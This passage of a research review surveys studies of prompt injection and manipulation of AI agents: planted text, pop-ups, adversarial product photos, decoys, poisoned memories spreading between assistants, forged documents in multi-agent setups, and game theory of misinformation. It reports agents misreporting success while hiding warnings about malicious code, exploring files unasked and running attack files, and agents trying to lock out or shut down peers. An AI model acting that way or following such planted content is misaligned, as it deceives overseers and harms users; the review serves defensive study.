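However, better models may also be harder to divert in the first place, and *It's a TRAP!* offers some evidence that they are. Korgul and colleagues used replicas of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. They paired each of 18 everyday tasks with each of 35 planted texts, giving 630 combinations per model. Each text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what everyone else is doing, with one of five known techniques for manipulating language models.

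An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link, which took it to an outside site. Korgul and colleagues chose this measure because an attacker who owns the next page controls everything the agent sees from then on. With this measure, they also didn't have to guess whether an agent that stopped halfway had refused or got lost.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that won a click |
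|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

GPT-5 was the best at ordinary work and also the hardest to redirect. Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on safety, but it completed so few ordinary tasks that incompetence may explain much of its ranking. A click rate also doesn't measure other kinds of harm. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent read the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without finishing its task.

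Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39.1% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses can therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and expect it to work on most of the others.

Small choices by the testers affected success rates at least as much as the choice of model. On the LinkedIn replica, attacks on three open models succeeded 52% of the time when the text was in the "About" section of the profile the agent was checking, and 4% of the time when it was in a random post. On the mail site, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66% of cases with planted buttons and 9% with planted links. Rewording up to a fifth of the text to match the user's task raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7%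 to 16.7% on a food delivery task.

That last result calls for some caution. GPT-5 rose only from one success in 35 to two on the calendar task, and stayed at zero on the other. Korgul and colleagues also describe these two tasks as the most vulnerable in the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with starting rates so far below the overall average of 25%.

### Pop-ups and notifications

Some attacks are fully visible and rely on the agent to react in a way that an experienced person would not. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added clickable boxes to the screens of agents that were using a desktop computer or a website. Most people would close or ignore such a box. An attacker might get one in front of an agent by buying advertising space.

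The agents clicked on pop-ups in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Their average success rate on the user's tasks fell from about 35% to 18%. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, or labelling them as advertisements, cut the click rate by no more than a quarter.

The 86% depends heavily on the generous assumption that the attacker knows what the user asked for. By default, the pop-up included a summary of the user's request, so clicking on it looked like part of the task. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for a desktop agent that saw only screenshots, and from 91.8% to 34.4% for one that also read the accessibility tree. On websites, it fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. An advertiser on a news site has to guess the request, but a seller on a shopping page can predict it fairly well.

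*Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that interrupt a phone agent with a text message notification. The attacker needs no access to the phone, and the message appears in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The notification banner takes up about 13% of a phone's screen, compared with about 1% of a laptop's, and often covers a search bar or button that the agent needs.

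Chen and colleagues tested two ways this could go wrong. The agent might believe the message, which in their main tests gave it a false report about its own task. Or the message might arrive while the model was choosing an action, which took roughly 3 to 12 seconds, and a tap that was right for the old screenshot could land on the notification instead. Scepticism about text would not prevent the second failure, because the agent acts before it has seen the message.

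With both combined, the highest attack success rate for any agent and model was 93% on a set of 61 easy Android tasks and 84% on a second set of 45 tasks in popular apps. An attack counted as successful if it affected the agent, whether or not any harm followed. The message alone misled one agent, running on the model GLM-4V-Plus, in 81% of tasks, but the agent's success rate at the user's tasks fell by only one percentage point.

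### A picture of a product

A seller on a large marketplace supplies its product photographs but can't add pop-ups. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tested whether a photograph alone could make an agent buy the wrong thing. They made 200 test pages modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with a cheap item and an expensive one, and had agents look for the cheapest. The attacker sells the expensive item and may alter only its photograph.

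In symbols, let $S(v)$ be the screenshot when the attacker's picture is $v$, and let $x$ be the user's request. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the picture such that

$$\mathcal{A}(x, S(v + \delta)) = \text{click on the expensive item}, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty < \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

The second condition limits the change in each pixel's colour values to about 3% of their full range. A shopper would see an ordinary photograph, unlike the soft drink picture in the StakeBench tests, which had visible promotional cues.

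Qian and Kang computed these changes on open models, whose inner workings they could inspect. Two agents built on open models picked the expensive item in 82% and 79% of the tests, compared with 4% when the picture was untouched. With random changes of the same size, the rate was only 7%, so the particular pattern matters. The method worked less often on closed models, which the attacker couldn't inspect. GPT-4o picked the expensive item in 41% of the tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%, up from 2%.

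The altered picture's effect on the model is less clear. In one open model, the share of attention on the images rose from 0.32 to 0.58, and the share on the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11. In their written reasoning, some agents acknowledged the high price and explained it away, others ignored it, and others assigned it to the wrong product. Qian and Kang treat these results as consistent with their explanation but not proof of it.

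The study's main weakness as a guide to real shops is that it assumes a predictable layout. To compute the change, the attacker needs either the screenshot the agent will see or a page template stable enough to predict where the product will appear, but real marketplaces rearrange their results for different shoppers and searches. Qian and Kang acknowledge that this assumption makes their attacker stronger than a merchant who uploads a picture without knowing where it will appear. The tests on closed models were even simpler, since the model saw one screenshot, named one place to click, and could not open the product page and look again.

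Another reason to be careful with the 35% to 41% for closed models is that it could reflect confusion rather than steering. Each page had only two products, so an agent that had merely lost the ability to compare prices would choose the expensive one about half the time. The 82% is harder to explain as confusion. The difference may not matter much to a merchant, since a confused agent still buys the expensive item more often than it should.

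### False leads, and who plants them

A planted lead can waste an agent's time even if the agent eventually sees through it. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AgentLSD* with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed website to find a secret string, the flag. They wrote 11 new exercises so that no model could have memorised the solutions. Then they added false leads to some pages, such as a signpost to an administrator's page that has nothing to do with the solution, or a notice suggesting that a wrong answer was right. Some of these leads told the agent to look in a particular place, but others steered it without giving any instruction.

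The clean and altered versions of each exercise had the same flaw, the same route to it and the same flag, so they could be compared directly. Six models captured 41% of the flags on the clean versions. The researchers then took the exercises that agents could usually solve, added one false lead at a time, and gave them to the strongest models.

Success rates fell sharply for some models and hardly at all for others. The most damaging kinds of lead reduced GPT-OSS 120B's captures by between half and two thirds, while Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. But nearly every model needed more work to succeed. Agents that still found the flag typically took 20 more turns and wrote about 2,000 more tokens of reasoning. In one exercise that Gemma normally solved in about 10 turns, a false error page added 39 turns, but Gemma still captured the flag in all five attempts, so its success rate would not show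 the effect. The trails of fake papers in the tests by Zhan and colleagues caused similar extra work.

Golinelli and colleagues also recorded whether an agent followed a lead and what happened next:

| Model | Runs in which it took the bait | Flags captured after taking it | Flags captured otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

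DeepSeek followed decoys most often but was harmed least. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about 4 for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that the ability to give up on a false lead protects an agent more than the ability to avoid one. That seems plausible, but the table can't establish it, because an agent that is already stuck is more likely to try a decoy. The researchers also ran only five attempts per combination and didn't test the effect of adding harmless text of the same length.

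The method comes from security staff, who have long planted fake passwords and files that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so that anyone who touches one is exposed as a likely intruder. When the intruder is an agent, the website's owner is the third party who manipulates it through its surroundings, and most people would approve. Even a decoy that fails to stop the intruder wastes its time and money. But criminals can use the same trick on an agent they expect to investigate a break-in. They can forge a log entry that marks the incident as resolved, and the agent may then stop investigating without having disobeyed anyone.

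### How to read an attack success rate

The figures in this section run from zero to 93%, and they measure different things. It helps to split an attack into stages. Let $E$ mean that the agent encounters the planted content, $D$ that the content diverts it, and $C$ that it completes what the attacker wanted. Then the chance that an attack succeeds in full is

$$P(E) \times P(D \mid E) \times P(C \mid D).$$

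WASP sends every agent straight to the page with the injection, so $P(E)$ is close to 1. For the o1 agent, $P(D \mid E)$ was 0.857 and $P(C \mid D)$ about 0.19, which gives the 16.7%. *It's a TRAP!* stops counting at the first click, so it leaves out $P(C \mid D)$, and its 43% for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 would do more damage than o1. The pop-up study counts steps instead of tasks, and an agent that meets a pop-up at every step has many chances to click on one.

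*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 83 attacks on agents that operate Android phones. When a security expert chose in advance where to plant each attack, the agents took a different route through the apps and never saw it in 12% to 23% of tests. A standard benchmark would record those runs as safe. If an agent misses the planted text in 23% of tests and the reported success rate is 40%, the attack succeeds in $0.40 / 0.77$, or about 52%, of the runs in which the agent sees it.

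Letting the attacker adapt made the largest difference. Jin and colleagues first used fixed texts based on existing benchmarks, which succeeded 6.8% of the time against an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then had an automated attacker watch the agent work, choose a promising moment, and revise its text after each failure, with up to 15 tries. It succeeded 85.1% of the time. Against GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone, the fixed texts succeeded 34.5% of the time, which made Gemini look about five times safer, but the adaptive attacker had the same 85.1% success rate against both.

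The 6.8% figure is probably too low even for a moderately careful attacker, because the fixed texts came from other apps and often didn't fit their new setting. The 85.1% figure is inflated by attacks in which the user has installed a tampered app, where success means only that the agent accepted a fake dialog box. With planted text alone, the adaptive attacker still succeeded 81.8% of the time, but it had to rehearse on a copy of the agent carrying out the same task. That is realistic for popular products, since an attacker can buy the same agent and try it on common requests, but a stranger's exact request is harder to know.

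| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Some of the models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A pop-up, with knowledge of the request | A click, counted per step | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | A phone notification and its timing | The agent is misled or disrupted | GPT-4o, GLM-4V-Plus | Up to 93% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | A post or comment | The attacker's goal is complete | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% to 17% |
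| Korgul and colleagues | Text in an editable field | One click | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | 13% to 43% |
| Qian and Kang | A product picture, with knowledge of the layout | The expensive item is chosen | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% to 41% on closed models |
| Jin and colleagues | Text or a fake dialog, fixed in advance | The goal is complete or the dialog accepted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GUI-Owl | 7% to 35% |
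| Jin and colleagues | The same, with up to 15 revisions | The same | The same | 85% to 86% |

Most of these percentages are out of date as estimates of present risk. The pop-up, notification and WASP results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, as do the closed-model results in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, although that paper appeared in April 2026. GPT-5, the newest model in *It's a TRAP!*, dates from August 2025. These studies still show that the channels exist and that agents have fallen for attacks through them, but they don't measure how often a current agent would.

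Developers' own tests of newer models give much lower figures. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model's largest safety gains for agents were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded, as well as a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

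That is a big change from Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, attacks on that model in a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with extra safeguards on. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with some risk. If the scenarios were independent trials, even a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

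The low figures for Claude and the 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from tests with different models, devices and attackers, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. The attacker that Jin and colleagues built writes new text for each task and learns from the agent's responses. A model could do very well against the first and still be vulnerable to the second.

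## What changes when agents share documents, memory or messages?

The attacks in the previous section mostly lasted for a single task. A planted sentence in a shared file can last much longer, because the file remains after the task ends and the next agent to open it reads the same text.

A shared file also seems more trustworthy because it comes from within the workplace. A review on a shopping site is obviously a stranger's opinion, but a report that a colleague attaches to a request looks like part of the job, even if the colleague got it from a stranger. Most such files are what they appear to be, so an agent that distrusted all of them would be useless. Several agents may also act on the same file. If one agent places orders from a false price list and another checks them against the same list, the check won't reveal the false prices.

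*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a simple example of how a file can change an agent's work. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to each write a complete answer sheet for an algebra quiz in a PDF. A PDF can contain machine-readable text that differs from the printed page. The quiz had two versions that showed the same five problems and an optional challenge, but the text layer of one also contained a sixth problem, a quadratic equation, which both assistants solved correctly.

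Both assistants noticed that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page and said so in their answer sheets. Codex wrote that it treated notes aimed at AI systems "as document content, not instructions". Neither assistant complied with a hidden request for a cryptographic signature. The sixth problem probably worked because it looked like the rest of the assignment.

Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment gives no failure rate. An extra equation is also harmless, and a teacher who read the note could cross out the answer. But an agent that pays invoices might handle an extra line in the same way, and a note to the user afterwards would come too late.

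### Poisoned knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a store of documents, such as a company's policies and product manuals, that an agent searches for facts. Retrieval software typically converts the question $q$ and each document $d$ into lists of numbers, and returns the documents whose numbers match the question best. If it returns only one document from the store $B$, the rule is

$$R(q, B) = \arg\max_{d \in B} \; \mathrm{Enc}(q)^{\top}\,\mathrm{Enc}(d),$$

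where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the conversion into numbers and $\arg\max$ picks the document with the highest score. The score measures similarity to the question. It doesn't depend on who wrote the document or whether it is true.

For a planted falsehood to mislead an agent, the attacker has to get a document containing it into the store, the software has to retrieve that document, and the agent has to accept the falsehood. The false-passage experiment by Zhan and colleagues measured only whether agents accepted the falsehood, since the researchers gave it to them directly. Its error rates therefore don't show how often a poisoned document would succeed in a store of thousands, where the attacker would first have to guess what people will ask. On a narrow question, though, such as the return policy for one product, the planted document may be the only relevant one in the store, so the agent would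 have no true passages to compare with it.

Attackers can also target a knowledge base without altering it. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes tests by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg in which a web page contained hidden instructions for an agent to look up a secret in a company's internal documents and send it to an outside server. The researchers made 1,068 attempts on each model. Some models complied consistently, others resisted nearly every attempt, and larger models were not reliably safer.

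### Memory that outlasts the task

Many assistants keep notes between sessions, often in a text file that their software later feeds back to the model. An attacker's text normally disappears when the history ($h_t$ in the first section's notation) ends. But if the agent has copied the text into its notes, the text becomes part of the next history too, even if the agent never reopens the original file. Because the text is now in the agent's own notes, the model may have no sign that a stranger wrote it. Franklin and colleagues point out that a stored item can look harmless and do damage only when the agent retrieves it for a particular later task, which makes it hard to catch when the agent saves it.

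*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether such text could also spread from one assistant's memory to another's. The researchers simulated 36 workflows in settings such as customer support, healthcare and home life. Each workflow involved 3 to 12 people, each with an assistant that had a private memory. The assistants couldn't message each other. They only read, wrote and edited files when their users asked, and the users then exchanged those files.

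The researchers planted an attack in one file. The attack contained a goal and instructions for remembering it and passing it on. The goal could be as mild as recording that the user prefers Coca-Cola or as serious as repeatedly running the attacker's software. The researchers counted an assistant as infected if the goal remained in its memory. An assistant that read the planted file was the first link in a chain, and an assistant infected by the first one's own file was the second.

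| Model | Assistants infected | Runs with at least one infection | Runs that reached a fourth link | Estimated chance of each further link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% | 0.98 |

The last column comes from a simple model of the chain. If $S(1)$ is the chance that the planted file infects anyone, and $p$ is the chance that the chain continues at each step, then the chance of reaching link $h$ is

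$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}.$$

The number of surviving chains halves about every two links when $p = 0.71$, but almost no chains die out when $p = 0.98$. Nearly all the DeepSeek chains stopped only because the simulation ended or no agents were left to infect.

An outside service run by the attacker helped the attack spread. Infected assistants sent their new files to the service, and it restored the full attack text. Without the service, the text degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased it. An employer that blocks uploads to unknown sites would therefore stop the version of the attack that produced these figures. Every assistant in a workflow also used the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack separately for each model. This took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. A workplace with a mix of models might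 slow the spread.

The infection rates also measure what the assistants remembered, not what they did. But between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent files to the attacker's service, which is a serious leak even when the goal is about soft drinks.

The researchers also ran simulations with 30 assistants. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections came from the file, either directly or through assistants it had infected. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, since the file could infect that assistant again.

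The assistants ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for personal agents, which by default didn't screen what they saved to memory. A separate test used an ordinary classifier to detect stored instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

### Reports from a trusted colleague

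Agents that work as a team depend on each other's reports. In a common design, a coordinating agent assigns work to specialists, such as one that reads files and another that runs code, and uses their reports to choose the next step. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how an outsider could exploit this. The attacker planted content that imitated a technical error report. The reading agent passed it on, and the coordinator treated it as the reading agent's own finding and had the attacker's code run.

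Averaged over the models, planted web pages succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on how the team was organised. The success rate for planted local files varied more, from 3% to 77%. Ordinary prompt injections got the teams to run the code in at most 1% of attempts, but Triedman and colleagues took these injections from three existing templates, so one written for these teams might have done better. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old.

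In several individual runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the coordinator without passing the warnings on. The coordinator then ordered it to run the code. In another run, the agents finished reading a harmless file, explored the rest of the folder without being asked, and found and ran one of the researchers' attack files, which nobody had sent them.

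### How fast can it spread?

In *Agent Smith*, an early study of spread between agents, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that accepts images. In each round, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its memory and asked the other about it. The researchers put one specially computed picture into one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents had it in memory and produced harmful text.

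They also derived a rule for when such an outbreak dies out. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the picture. In a random pair, the chance that a carrier is asking a non-carrier is $c(1-c)$. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the picture then takes hold. There are half as many pairs as agents, so the share of carriers rises by $\beta c(1-c)/2$ per round. Carriers also lose the picture as newer ones push it out of memory, and $\gamma$ is the chance of this in each round. Together,

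$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

When few agents carry the picture, $1-c$ is close to 1, so the share of carriers grows only if $\beta/2$ is greater than $\gamma$. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, the picture disappears. Otherwise, the share settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. For example, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, three quarters of the agents end up carrying it. A defence can therefore stop the outbreak without blocking every transmission, as long as agents recover quickly enough.

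In the worst case, where every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds longer to infect than a million. But this speed depends on random mixing, and people don't share files at random. In the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infections grew at a roughly constant rate of about one new assistant every two time steps. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. A widely read file, such as a team's standard template, is probably more dangerous than you would expect from the number of agents in a company.

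Messages can also change as they spread. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (*Mind Viruses*, 2026) designed ideas that agents adopted and passed on. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Some ideas survived ten such meetings largely intact, but others changed. For instance, a message about American dominance turned into a concern for the Linux software the agents were running on.

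Their other experiment put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread. Harmful beliefs spread less readily than benign ones. A belief in the supremacy of AI systems took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When harmful beliefs spread, agents often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that hadn't adopted them. One agent labelled a colleague hostile and told the others to lock it out of the code.

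The agents clearly changed how they treated each other, but the researchers caused this by planting the belief in the first agent's system prompt rather than in a document. An outsider normally can't edit a system prompt. The researchers also found that a brief warning in the other agents' system prompts made them almost completely immune, and concluded that the risk was real but currently limited.

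### An editable constitution

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a document can turn one live agent against another. They ran six agents on OpenClaw with email, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

A researcher who was not the principal of an agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. He later added "holidays" with special rules of conduct, one of which required Ash to try to make other agents shut down. Ash then sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. Shapira and colleagues report this as an attempt and don't say that Flux shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed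 them as banned. Without being told to, it shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis too.

The researcher influenced Ash directly as well as through the document, first winning it over in conversation and later reminding it to check which holiday it was. This was an authorised test, so it shows that an outsider can deliberately steer one live agent against another, but not that anyone has done so in ordinary use.

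Ash could have checked the document by asking its principal, Chris, who was on the same Discord server, whether he approved of the rules. Shapira and colleagues instead emphasise that Ash could neither question why it was following the rules nor detect that an outsider was changing them. Asking Chris would have helped only if Ash could recognise him. In another of their tests, a researcher changed his display name to "Chris" and opened a new private channel, and Ash accepted him as its principal. Discord gives each account a permanent number, so Ash could have detected the impostor if it had had Chris's number on file.

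Other attempts to use an agent against its peers failed. When a researcher asked one to broadcast an attack disguised as a system update, it decoded the hidden part and refused. It also rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. The constitution may have worked because its rules looked like community customs rather than commands, but the researchers ran no controlled comparison to test this.

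### The vending machine's forged board minutes

In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal described a similar case in its own newsroom. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had installed a vending machine run by an agent called Claudius, which ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. After journalists talked the first version into giving its goods away, the companies installed a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while, Claudius refused discounts and special requests.

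Then the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a forged PDF stating that the business existed partly to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom. She added forged minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius relayed the decision to Seymour. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted it, and everything was free again.

The forged papers changed how a subordinate agent treated its supervisor, and then how the supervisor responded. As in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, a false claim reached the agent in charge as a report from another agent. The Journal's account mentions no company register, signature or contact at Anthropic that either agent could have used to check the papers. The minutes named people in the Slack channel as directors, but asking them would have meant asking journalists who had been haggling with Claudius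 for weeks.

The documents may not have been decisive. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its input had filled up with instructions and old conversations. Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. The first Claudius had also cut every price to zero after a reporter cited a fake company rule in the chat, without providing a document.

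A later vending agent from Andon Labs was still vulnerable, even without forged documents. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had made the agent in OpenAI's office cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The attacker had first tried its attacks on a simulation of the vending machine.

### Can agents check with each other?

Sharing information sometimes made the agents in *Agents of Chaos* safer. A researcher asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. The two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Although no human had told them to compare their experiences, Doug warned Mira that the request resembled an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests from that person in future.

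In another test, both agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their real principal, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the claim and congratulated each other on spotting the trick. But they had confirmed Andy's identity by messaging the Discord account that the sender said was compromised. If the claim had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer, and both agents would have believed it.

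## How can altered information change whether agents cooperate or compete?

An agent that deals with other agents has to guess what they will do, based on what it has read and seen. Someone who changes that guess can change the agent's choice, even if every price and reward stays the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains when this can work.

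### A stag hunt between two agents

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any one of them could leave to chase a hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) turns the story into a game with numerical payoffs, which also fit two purchasing agents. Suppose two cafés each have an agent that buys coffee, and a supplier offers a discount on a joint order. If both agents commit, each café saves 4 (in hundreds of dollars, say). If only one commits, the order falls through and that café saves nothing. Buying alone saves 3, whatever the other café does.

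| First agent's choice | Second agent commits | Second agent buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the joint order | 4 each | 0 for the first, 3 for the second |
| Buy alone | 3 for the first, 4 × 0 = 0 for the second | 3 each |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each agent makes a definite choice. Either both commit or both buy alone, and in each case neither agent gains by changing its choice if the other doesn't. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

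Let $p$ be the chance, in the first agent's view, that the second will commit. Committing then saves $4p$ on average and buying alone saves 3, so committing is the better choice only if

$$4p \geq 3, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \geq 0.75.$$

Suppose both agents start with $p = 0.8$. Each expects to save 3.2 by committing, so both commit and the cafés save 8 between them. Then a false report on a trade website claims that cafés often back out of joint orders, which lowers $p$ to 0.7 for both agents. Each now expects to save only 2.8 by committing, so both buy alone and the cafés save 6 between them. The supplier's offer hasn't changed, and the report contained no instructions. Afterwards, each agent can see that the other didn't commit, so the report will seem right.

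A drop from 0.95 to 0.85 would have changed nothing, so a false report is most damaging when trust is already close to the threshold. Larger groups need more trust. If the order needs ten cafés and each agent thinks the other nine decide independently, committing makes sense only if $p^9 \geq 0.75$, which requires $p$ to be at least about 0.97.

Cooperation may also be hard to restore once the report has been corrected. In the standard models that Skyrms reviews, a group in which everyone plays safe goes back to playing safe after a small disturbance, because anyone who tries cooperating does worse. He suggests that cooperation may still recover if agents can choose their partners, since cooperators tend to find each other and prosper, and others may copy them. It may also recover if one central agent deals with all the rest and rarely changes its strategy, since a switch by that agent will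 probably bring everyone else along within two rounds. But a switch away from cooperation can spread the same way, so redirecting one central agent could also end cooperation throughout a group.

### When beliefs about the other agent don't matter

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, each party gains by defecting (not cooperating), but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Skyrms's example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will defect whether it thinks the other is 10% or 99% likely to cooperate, so no report about the other agent's intentions can change its choice.

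Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose there is a 60% chance of another round after each one, and an agent can either always defect or follow a "trigger" strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Two trigger agents earn an expected total of $3/(1-0.6) = 7.5$ each. A defector who meets a trigger agent earns 7 and leaves the trigger agent with 4, while two defectors earn 5 each. These payoffs form a stag hunt, and with them the trigger strategy is better if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to follow it too.

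Beliefs about the future now matter as well. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, two trigger agents have a reason to go on cooperating only if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A false rumour that a trading partner is about to close could end cooperation, even between agents that have always dealt fairly with each other.

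### Choosing what others learn

Economists study this kind of influence as information design. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes a designer who can choose what the players learn but can't change their payoffs or force them to act. The designer first commits to a rule for turning the state of the world into messages. The players know the rule, receive their messages and then do whatever suits them best.

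Their simplest example has one firm, which is deciding whether to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing earns $x$ in the good state, where $x$ is between 0 and 1, and loses 1 in the bad state, so a firm that knows nothing more won't invest. A government wants as much investment as possible and sends the firm recommendations. Let $p_G$ and $p_B$ be the chances that it recommends investing in the good and bad states. The firm will follow the advice only if investing pays on average when the government recommends it:

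$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_G\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_B \geq 0.$$

Bergemann and Morris call this condition obedience. With $x = 0.55$, the government does best by recommending investment every time the state is good and 55% of the time when it is bad. The firm then invests 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% if it could see the state. Its average payoff is zero, compared with 0.275 under full information. The firm knows how the government chooses its recommendations, but it still can't do better by ignoring them.

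A firm with its own information is harder to steer only if that information is good enough to affect its decision. In this example, a private signal that is right 60% of the time gives no protection, because the firm would not invest even after a favourable signal. A signal that is right 70% of the time limits what the government can achieve. This suggests that a second source helps an agent only if the agent would act on it.

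With two firms, the designer must also decide whether to tell them the same thing. If each firm earns a little more when both invest, a public message is best for the designer, because each firm knows the other got the same advice. If each earns a little less when both invest, separate private messages work better, because they leave each firm unsure what the other will do. A website that shows different pages to different agents can send private messages as easily as public ones.

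This designer's rule is public, so the firm knows how often to expect bad advice and allows for it, whereas an attacker lies. If the agent believes the lie, the attacker can achieve more than the theory allows, because the obedience condition no longer limits it. The attacker may achieve nothing if the agent suspects a lie.

Experiments with people suggest that how much communication helps players cooperate depends on the payoffs. The game theorist Robert Aumann conjectured that in one version of the stag hunt, an agreement to cooperate gives no information about what the players will do, because even a player who intends to play safe does better if the other cooperates, and so has a reason to promise cooperation (Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that communication moved players towards the better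 outcome, but that its effect depended on the payoffs, as Aumann's argument implies. In the café example, an agent that intends to buy alone gains nothing by misleading the other agent, so what it says is more credible. A stranger's report is harder to judge, because the agent may not know what the stranger stands to gain.

### Changing payoffs with promises

An outsider can also change the payoffs themselves by promising money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an interested party that can't change the rules, forbid any choice or fine anyone, but that everyone trusts to pay what it promises. The $k$ in the title is the amount the party ends up paying, which can be zero.

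In one example, two agents each choose between a fast service and a slow one, and each gets half the usual value if both agents pick the same one.

| An agent's own choice | Payoff if the other picks fast | Payoff if the other picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 6 |
| Slow | 4 | 2 |

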